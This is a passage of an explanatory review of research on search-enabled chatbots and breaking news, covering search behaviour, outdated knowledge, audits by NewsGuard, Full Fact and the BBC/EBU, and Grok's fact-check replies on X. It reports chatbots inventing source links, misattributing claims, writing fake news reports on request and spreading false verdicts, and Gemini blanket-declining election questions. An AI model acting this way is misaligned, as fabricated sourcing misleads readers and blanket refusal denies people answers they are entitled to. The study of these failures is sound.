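Models differ widely in whether they choose to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts, taken from conversations donated by users, to models from four companies. Another model then scored the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5. For the prompts on which a model had searched, the researchers also collected answers with search switched off.

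| Model | Prompts with a search | Factual score with search | Same prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Part of the difference comes from the instructions that companies give their models about when to search. Amani and colleagues swapped the published instructions of two OpenAI models. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat, while GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own and 169 with o4-mini's. The model therefore matters more than its instructions, and a company can't fully correct a model's tendency to search too little by telling it to search.

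Many of these everyday requests needed no search, so 14% is not necessarily too low. Claude searched often, but its answers were no better. However, the scoring model came within one point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time, so small differences in scores are unreliable.

News questions test a model's reluctance to search better than general-knowledge questions do. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan turned search on, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and for only two of the 200 general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of them right. It did not search for the other 152 and abstained on 90 of them, although one search could have found the answer. The researchers had told both Mistral and Grok to search only for current information or obscure facts, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the gap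 between them. A coding error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving the instruction.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored much higher on news questions that contained a time cue, meaning a year or a word such as "recent" or "today". About 58% of the questions had one. The researchers gave a model one point for each question on which it searched and answered correctly, subtracted one for nearly every question on which it didn't search, and took the average. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. Some of the drop may come from searches that failed because the question gave no date, since the score also depends on the answer being right.

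Wired asked why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader, without giving a date or any hint that this had just happened (quoted in *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News*, 2026). Most social media posts also lack these cues, as does a reply that asks only "is this true?". However, a bot that answers on a platform has the time of the post, and its builder can add it to every prompt.

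Models sometimes don't search even when given a clear cue. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) tested models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after their knowledge cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The table also shows a simple alternative Kale built, which always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Questions with a search | Correct, model decides | Correct, always searching |
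|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Every answer a model gave without searching was wrong. These made up about 18% to 40% of errors, depending on the model. In the rest, the model searched and still got the answer wrong, mostly because of a poor query or poor sources. The simple alternative scored about 20 points higher, but Kale's choice of questions favoured it, because their answers appeared in the top one or two results of an ordinary web search. Search also made the models overconfident. On questions about older facts, the average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.27 when it could search.

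### Two weeks of same-day questions

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on fresh news, which ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about articles from six BBC services in different languages, and six chatbots with search answered them, usually within 24 hours of the articles' publication. Over the 14 days, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

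These are good results only weeks after the Maduro test, but the conditions were favourable. The BBC is easy to find in a search, and the prompts stated the day's date, a cue that Wired's question lacked. The multiple-choice format also helped. Even without search, the models got 51% to 61% right, against 20% for random guessing. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions in April, accuracy fell by 11% to 13% for the best systems and by 16% to 17% on average.

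More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none, and a model that found the right article almost always extracted the right answer. The problem was worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Models answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details. Models are therefore likely to check a rumour less accurately in a language with little coverage online than in English.

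The researchers also changed details in some questions to give them a false premise. In the Lindmouth example, such a question might ask which company employed the four workers who died, when nobody had died. Models that scored 88% to 96% on questions without a false premise scored 19% to 70% on these, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

This is the opposite of the mistake over Maduro, when two chatbots rejected a true premise. Without evidence from a search, a model can't tell a true premise about this morning from a false one, so training it to challenge improbable questions would make it accept fewer false premises but reject more true ones. In the test with altered questions, the chatbot that spotted the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy, behind one that spotted only 59% but was better at finding the right facts.

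*Introducing NewsBench*, an audit by the company Forum AI, ranks the chatbots very differently. It put 3,136 prompts on news and current affairs to four chatbots in the months before the 2026 US midterm elections and checked each whole answer for any factual error. ChatGPT had errors in about 9% of its answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. The chatbot versions differed from those in the BBC test, and the questions were not limited to events hours old. A long answer also has more room for error than a choice among five options, which may explain why Grok did well in one test and badly in the other. Forum AI used AI judges to mark the answers, after adjusting the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

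One of Claude's errors seems to come from outdated knowledge. Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

### When new text meets old memory

A model may search and still not use what it finds. The AI notes from 2025 that treated Donald Trump as out of office also contained details of recent events. According to CJR's analysis, one of them, about an incident involving ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, cited ABC News. That citation is worrying because it makes an outdated fact look like a reported one. Even X can't see the developers' methods, so the outdated fact could have come from the model's memory or from an old page.

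Sometimes a model has learned the newer fact as well as the outdated one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open-weight models on questions about who holds an office. It selected cases where a model named the former holder, although other prompts could get the current one. Putting the date at the start of the prompt corrected 61% to 81% of these answers.

Giving a model the current date isn't always enough. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the day's date and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model searched once and received 18 results but opened none. It then confirmed the claim with a link to PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

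This was one of 225 facts in the study that had changed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. It is the closest thing to a repeat of Wired's test on a newer model, and the January fault did not recur. Luna searched in all 1,747 of its trials with search enabled. When it gave a verdict, it was right 97.5% of the time with search and 55.7% from memory. However, the changes were up to several months old and every prompt stated the date, so the result is weak evidence of how Luna would handle an event one hour old with no date in the question.

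Luna still opened no page in 53.6% of its trials and relied on snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. To test whether this matters, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten saved results for each fact. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For sports transfers, the open-weight models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time from snippets and 2.1% from a page they had opened and cited.

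The questions on which models skip the pages may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which three models checked 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. When Google's gemma-4-31b had to choose what to open from the search results, it endorsed 14 of the 50 claims and opened no page in those cases. With the athlete's Wikipedia page already in the prompt, it endorsed none. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47 without the page in the prompt and one of 50 with it. The small qwen3-8b still endorsed eight of 49 with the page in the prompt, half as many as before.

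A language model processes its input in layers. To find out why the page sometimes fails, Walters and colleagues estimated how strongly each layer of the three models favoured each club as the next word. The prompt listed the old club among several true facts about the player, and one version added his current Wikipedia page. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had raised the new club's score but had not lowered the old club's enough.

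These measurements don't prove what causes the error, but the set-up resembles a request to check a post, where the prompt also contains both the outdated claim and the evidence against it. Simply repeating the whole question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failed checks on such lists of facts.

Source links did little to protect users from outdated answers. When the models answered an open question with an outdated fact and cited a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, compared with 6 of 694 when the answer was current. A user who opened the link would usually have found the correction, but a cited source makes checking seem unnecessary.

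Facts that change, such as who holds an office or how many people have died in an accident, may be the hardest to correct with text in the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that how often a fact changes was the most consistent sign that such text would fail to change a model's answer, and a better predictor of failure than how well known the fact was.

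### When the newest page is wrong

Stronger models make a related mistake when the pages they retrieve disagree. For *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected difficult questions about changing facts from three existing benchmarks. With search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%. For each wrong answer, software checked whether the model had retrieved the evidence it needed, then ran the model again with only that evidence. If the new answer was right, the software added the other pages and ran the model once more. Most often, the model had retrieved the evidence but the other pages misled it.

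Suzgun and colleagues had found that chatbots mostly had trouble finding the source. Their results probably differ from those of Hu and colleagues because the questions were different. A single page settles a question about one BBC article, whereas Hu and colleagues chose facts with old and new versions online and took some questions from a benchmark whose writers had revised each one until leading models failed it. A developing story can pose both problems, since the page that settles a claim may be hard to find at first and may later appear among outdated reports.

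Hu and colleagues show that choosing the newest page can give a wrong answer. One of their examples is the question of who has won the most Album of the Year awards. An article from before February 2024 lists two people who were tied at the time. A 2026 page lists Taylor Swift, but this answers a narrower question, because she has the most wins among artists. Another 2026 page, on an unreliable site, republishes the old tie under a new date. Many earlier benchmarks did not test for this problem because nearly all their misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by choosing the latest.

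Some newer pages misreport Wired's Maduro test. *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News*, which quotes Wired's question, calls the capture a "fictional event" with fabricated social media posts. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* describes it as a "fabricated scenario" that Wired used to see how chatbots handle false information. Both descriptions wrongly make ChatGPT's denial the right answer. A model with outdated knowledge would make exactly this mistake when summarising Wired's article, although a careless person could make it too.

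A search about Maduro himself will turn up far more correct reports than wrong ones. A model that searches for how chatbots handled the news will find fewer pages, and may find that these two agree with each other and with its own outdated knowledge.

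## Audits of chatbots on false claims in circulation

Most of the same-day tests used true stories, but fact-checkers and other auditors have asked chatbots about rumours, fake pictures and propaganda that were already spreading.

### Full Fact's list of errors

Full Fact (2026), the charity whose monitoring tools fact-checkers use to find claims, tested several chatbots on fake content and false claims before and after publishing its own articles about that material. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its own article and six afterwards. The chatbots included Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini.

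Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified a video of Spanish football fans as a protest in Albania. Another video showed an Indian community event in Blackburn, which Grok identified as a city council meeting and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a viral video of a parish council meeting held in December 2020. Live search probably helps less with this material than with written claims, because searching for a caption mostly finds other posts with the same caption, not the older copy of the footage that would settle the matter.

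Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. The table shows four of them.

| Item | Wrong before Full Fact's article | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video of a September 2025 march, captioned as one from May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
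| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Grok |

Counting each model separately, that is 12 errors before and five after. The remaining repeated error was of the opposite kind, as Gemini 3.1 Pro kept labelling real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. In the sixth error, which was new, Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, although he had taken office in January.

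Assuming Full Fact repeated all its questions, most of the errors disappeared once a correction was online. That would fit the PolitiFact results on search, but the companies may also have updated their models between the tests, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two tries. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted to an error rate.

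### NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, has audited the leading chatbots since 2024 and publishes how often they spread false claims. The audits were monthly at first and are now quarterly. The claims come from NewsGuard's own database of falsehoods, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, and testers use them in the month they are spreading. A recent audit used ten claims.

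Testers put each claim to each chatbot in three ways. In the Lindmouth example, an "innocent" user might ask whether four workers died in the leak. A user with a "leading" prompt might ask why the port authority hid the deaths. A "malign actor" might ask for a ready-to-publish news report about them. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign actor prompts on the grounds that real users include people with an agenda and people who make propaganda.

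It is reasonable to test whether chatbots will write fake reports on request, but averaging those results with their answers to questions mixes two abilities. If a third of the prompts request fake reports, a chatbot that answered every question correctly and wrote every fake report would count as repeating false claims 33% of the time. For someone who wants to know whether a post is true, only the answers to questions matter.

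The newest edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers 11 chatbots in May 2026, but the public announcement gives no rate. NewsGuard's latest overall figure is from January 2026, when the same 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of cases.

The earlier rounds below come from three 2025 NewsGuard publications: *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* for the two Augusts, *AI False Claims Monitor* for June, and *AI False Claim Monitor* for July.

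| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate at which chatbots repeat false claims varies too much between rounds to show a trend. Each round tests only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats under every prompt adds ten percentage points. NewsGuard attributes the high rate in June to the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, both of which coincided with that round.

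Scores for individual chatbots are based on even fewer answers, 30 each in August 2025. Going by the percentages The Decoder published, Inflection's Pi repeated the false claim in 17 answers, Perplexity in 14, ChatGPT in 12, Gemini in five and Claude in three. The gap between Pi and Claude is probably real, at least for those ten claims, but the gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity could easily be due to chance.

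### Refusing or answering

The fall in unanswered questions is much clearer, and NewsGuard attributes it to web search. In 2024 many chatbots cited their knowledge cutoff or declined sensitive topics. By August 2025 they searched the web and answered every question, sometimes from bad sources.

Search is only part of the explanation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies both gave chatbots access to the web and trained them to decline fewer prompts. Perplexity does not fit NewsGuard's account well, because it was already a search product in August 2024, when it debunked every claim. A year later, it repeated nearly half of the claims tested. Something else must have changed, perhaps its model, the pages it found or the ten claims used in the test.

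Whether chatbots got worse over that year depends on how one counts refusals. NewsGuard's headline finding was that the rate of false answers nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%. But if refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% (18% false answers plus 31% refusals) to 35%. Out of every 100 prompts, the chatbots repeated 17 more falsehoods, debunked 14 more and refused 31 fewer. So the change did harm overall only if a refusal does less than 55% (17/31) of the harm of a false answer.

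That is probably true of a bot that replies in public. It is less obvious when one person asks in private, since someone who gets no answer will look elsewhere and may do worse there.

Before the British general election of July 2024, Gemini often declined to answer election questions while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. A rule against a whole topic blocks easy questions along with hard ones, and it doesn't help with false claims on other topics, such as a chemical leak. Abstaining is more useful after a search has found too little evidence, but giving a model search doesn't automatically make it abstain in those cases, as GPT-5.4's results on health claims showed.

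### Sourcing errors in ordinary news answers

Chatbots also misuse sources when nobody is trying to trick them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on 30 audience questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the questions in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

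The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers and named a source that readers could not trace in 54%. For example, it credited CBC News with an account of the Los Angeles fires but linked to five other sites.

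The test's design may have increased the number of false credits. Each broadcaster began its questions by asking the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini sometimes credited the broadcaster without doing so. People who don't make this request might see fewer false credits.

Some of the faults would be serious in a fact-check. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. ClaimCheck's rule that a claim without sources is false leads to the same mistake. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the Czech military's secret service had designated a spreader of Russian disinformation. Three of the assistants invented links, some to the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed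 an invented link to its site would think NRK had quietly deleted an article.

Assistants had the most trouble with questions whose answers change. Of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles from different times. Early death tolls stay online after newer counts replace them.

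The BBC had run a smaller version six months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The improvement may have been larger, since the first round used mostly paid chatbots and the second used free ones.

The study's models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced, so its percentages are poor estimates for late 2026. The EBU was still quoting those percentages in its July 2026 call for AI regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

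### How copied pages fill the results

Anyone with several websites and a language model can publish hundreds of copies of a false claim in minutes, long before the first correction appears. A chatbot that searches for the claim before then may get ten results that all repeat it.

Suppose a search engine picked ten results at random from all the pages on a claim. The chance that none of the ten is reliable would be:

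| Pages repeating the claim | Reliable pages | Chance of no reliable page in ten results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6% |
| 200 | 5 | 78% |
| 200 | 100 | 2% |

Real search engines favour well-known sites, so the 78% is a worst case. But they can only promote a reliable page if one exists. Large stories are safer because a hundred newsrooms covering an event can outweigh 200 copies, as the last row shows.

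A fake report in the style of the Romanian news outlet Digi24 claimed that the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", and included an AI-generated recording of his voice. When NewsGuard asked about the claim in August 2025, six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, according to Euronews (2025).

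A chatbot can mislead readers with a false claim even when it expresses doubt about it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that in July 2026, testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had published no such story. The caveat that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

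### Seeding or gaps in coverage

Researchers disagree about why Russian falsehoods end up in chatbots' answers. NewsGuard mainly blames deliberate seeding, the mass publication of pages meant for search engines and AI models. It reports that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, though many of the articles probably didn't contain any of those claims.

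An earlier audit, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), had similar results. It tested chatbots on 19 narratives from fake local news sites set up by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. The chatbots repeated the narratives in 32% of their answers and cited some of the sites as authorities.

A rival explanation is that chatbots make errors wherever reliable coverage is scarce, regardless of who wrote the unreliable pages. In a working paper, Morgan Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

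NPR's own test, run with NewsGuard, fits this account better. They asked the six most popular chatbots in the United States one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters. All six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and reporters had covered the event widely. The chatbots also cited state-run or state-aligned sites about as often as those sites appeared in ordinary search results. The rate would probably be higher if networks had found a special way to get their content into chatbots' answers.

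A chatbot can also cite such a site without presenting its claims as true. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found state-controlled sources in 35% of chatbots' answers on foreign policy and in 51% of ChatGPT's. Yet ChatGPT made the fewest factual errors in that audit. Quoting a government's outlet for the government's position is normal journalism. But NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. This pattern would appear whether or not those sources caused the failures, since a model with few good pages to draw on will use more bad ones.

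The two explanations overlap, because flooding the web works best when little else has been written about a claim. But the lack of other coverage seems to matter more. The 3.6 million figure counts the articles the network published and doesn't measure their effect on chatbots, and the chatbots Full Fact tested misidentified many videos that no government had any reason to push. A better test would compare seeded claims with equally obscure ones that nobody had seeded. The result would affect the remedy, because blocking a list of sites would deal with known networks but leave the chatbot with no sources on the claim.

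Governments that control the press can also create gaps in reliable information, without flooding the web with false claims. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that the ten leading chatbots failed on more than half of the prompts in Russian and in Chinese, counting refusals as failures, and did better in English. NPR also cites a study in Nature in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

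### From audit scores to everyday errors

None of these audits measures how often chatbots err in ordinary use. Google raised this objection with NPR, calling the test questions "rare", and the objection is reasonable. If one news question in 50 is about a false claim in circulation, and a chatbot repeats 28% of such claims, then about 0.6% of its news answers repeat one. The share would be much higher for a bot that people tag under suspicious posts. The EBU's questions are closer to ordinary use, but they were also a fixed list of 30.

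Few audits account for the errors that users would encounter without a chatbot. NPR's did, and found that chatbots left a false narrative unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than those links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed searches, the company went back to refusing, and Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

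Audit results depend on when the test is run as well as on which claims are chosen. NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats its audits weeks later will probably get different results, partly because debunks have appeared by then. Some of the narratives NPR tested were already seven months old, so its three-quarters figure is weak evidence of how chatbots handle a claim on its first day.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims, which AI companies could use to fix the problem it reports. It chooses the claims, writes the prompts and grades the answers itself, but it gives researchers fresh claims and prompts on request so that others can check its work.

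A test of only false claims also rewards blanket disbelief. A chatbot that called every story a hoax would get a perfect score from NewsGuard, but it would have wrongly denied the capture of Maduro. Including true but unlikely reports would reveal this flaw and take auditors very little extra work.

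## Records of fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X

Users on X choose what to ask Grok and Perplexity, and both the questions and the replies are public, so researchers can count what people ask and compare the answers with other judgements. The largest collection is in *@Grok Is This True?*, which covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, which implies a total of about 22 million.

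### Who asks, and about what

Users mostly asked about politics, the economy and current events. The wording "@grok is this true" accounts for 447,083 posts, and Indicator reports that it was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on X. The total number of requests depends on what counts as one. It is 1,555,275 in a September 2026 revision of the study, which Wack and Warren cite.

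*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a larger share of fact-check requests, 17.8%, in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first 12 weeks on X. The study used a language model to judge the purpose of each message and included all languages, and either difference could explain the larger share. Most messages in the sample were not in English, so the 1.67 million requests leave out much of what people ask Grok.

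Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users had tagged Grok only once, and that its replies usually reached few people. A wrong verdict therefore mostly misleads the person who asked, but some spread further. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, Grok said in July 2025 that a photo of a girl seeking food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State in 2014, and users repeated the claim and urged others to flag the genuine photo as misinformation.

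Rand, one of the researchers who studied the 1.67 million requests, reported that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely to have their posts questioned. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds did in earlier studies.

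Since Grok's users lean Republican, the result can't come only from Democrats asking a bot that favors their side. The bots' sources could still bias the ratings, as the left-leaning citations in the PolitiFact test suggest. The figures are also weak evidence of how often each party's supporters post falsehoods, because they cover only posts that someone chose to question.

### About half of the questioned posts were probably true

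Wack and Warren collected newer requests, a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". After they removed deleted posts and questions about replies, 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts remained. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then sorted Grok's answers by verdict. To check the sorting, two people coded 100 of the answers. They agreed with Claude on 96% to 97% of the answers that both they and Claude classified as plainly true or false, but on only 74% when mixed and declined answers were included.

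Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Of the 24,439 posts that got an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed. It declined to judge the other 2.1% or said that it could not verify them. That is very few for a bot that people often ask about news, although it may have judged some claims mixed that it should have left open. Most answers gave readers little to check. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence.

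Excluding mixed and declined answers, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true. This estimate relies on Grok being right or its errors in each direction cancelling out. To test this, Wack and Warren gave a sample of 600 requests to Perplexity's search model, whose judgements put the share at 50.2%. The two figures are close, though a second chatbot is a weak check. The share was between 49% and 58% in every named topic, from religion to climate.

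If the estimate is right, half of the demand is for confirmation that a claim is true, which other fact-checking systems rarely provide. Wack and Warren calculated that 39 professional organisations rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true, and X never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate. A reader who doubts a true report will usually get an answer only from Grok.

Fact-check requests are also a useful filter for monitoring because a high share of the questioned posts are false. In the earlier example, only 16% of the detector's flags on the whole stream were correct. If half of the questioned posts were false, about 95% of its flags on those posts would be correct.

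### Agreement with human fact-checkers

These counts don't measure how often the bots are right. In the study of the 1.67 million requests, human fact-checkers also rated 100 of the posts. Grok's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The study reports that both bots' rates were significantly lower than the human rate.

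With 100 posts, chance alone could move any of these figures by about ten points. The September 2026 revision used 188 posts, and the gap nearly vanished. According to Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap shrank mostly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often on the larger set.

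Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, and a simple model shows how the two are related. Suppose every post is either true or false, and each fact-checker is right with probability p, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

Agreement between fact-checkers = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 64.0% of the time, p is about 0.76. A bot that is right with probability q agrees with a fact-checker when both are right or both are wrong:

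Agreement between bot and fact-checker = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Solving for q gives the bot's accuracy.

| Sample | Bot | Bot agrees with fact-checkers | Fact-checkers agree with each other | Implied accuracy, fact-checkers | Implied accuracy, bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 posts | Grok | 54.5% | 64.0% | 76% | 59% |
| 100 posts | Perplexity | 57.7% | 64.0% | 76% | 65% |
| 188 posts | Grok-3 | 57.9% | 59.3% | 72% | 68% |

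Under these assumptions, a perfect bot would agree with a fact-checker on only 76% of the first sample. Grok's shortfall of 9.5 points in agreement corresponds to about 18 points in accuracy.

The assumptions are rough. Many posts deserve a mixed verdict, and with more than two possible ratings, the same level of agreement could mean higher accuracy. But fact-checkers who read the same articles may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would overstate their accuracy.

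The fact-checkers also rated the posts after the event, while the bot answered when users asked. A cautious reply that was right at the time can therefore count as a disagreement, as with the DMX claim.

Among posts that Community Notes had called misleading, the bots judged 21% to 28% to be true, according to Glauser's report on the study's first version. Some of these notes may object to a post's framing rather than its central claim. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the notes shown on posts that Grok had judged true disputed only the framing, the context or a side detail. Posts that Grok judged false were about four times as likely to have a shown note as posts it judged true (7.0% against 1.6%), which suggests that its verdicts are informative even though they are often wrong.

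### Why Grok did better through its programming interface

The researchers also put posts to Grok through its programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. The API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their agreement rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other. Rand gives 64% for Grok-4, the same as the rate between fact-checkers.

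This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show what the public bot could have done at the time. Many of the bot's replies came from Grok 3, an older model. The researchers must also have queried the interface after the posts appeared, so a version with live search could have found corrections that didn't exist when the bot replied. The bot's humorous persona and the public threads it answers in may also affect its verdicts. With only 100 posts, the comparison can show that a large difference between the two rates is unlikely, but not that they are equal.

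### When the two bots disagree

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both bots rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. At least one of them was wrong each time, so the bots gave flatly wrong verdicts on at least 6.8% of these posts on average. They disagreed more mildly on about a third of the posts, for example when one bot rated a post true and the other gave a mixed verdict.

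In Wack and Warren's 2026 test, Perplexity's search model backed 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, and contradicted Grok on 64 of 355 posts (18%). These figures leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts that Perplexity could not resolve. In the 2025 data, at least 20.5% of pairs of firm verdicts were contradictory (13.6 ÷ (13.6 + 52.6)), so the bots' consistency probably improved only slightly.

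Agreement between Grok and Perplexity can also mislead users, because both search the same web. According to a false rumour in June 2025, data from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard reports that both bots' X accounts confirmed the rumour, and that six of the 11 leading chatbots repeated it six days after it first appeared.

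### One fake airport video, 312 replies

That rumour spread during the war between Israel and Iran. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group that investigates disinformation, examined Grok's replies in the first days of the war. The researchers used a monitoring tool to find about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025. They then used GPT-4.1 to pick out the nearly 130,000 posts connected with the conflict. Almost half of these were mainly about misinformation and verification.

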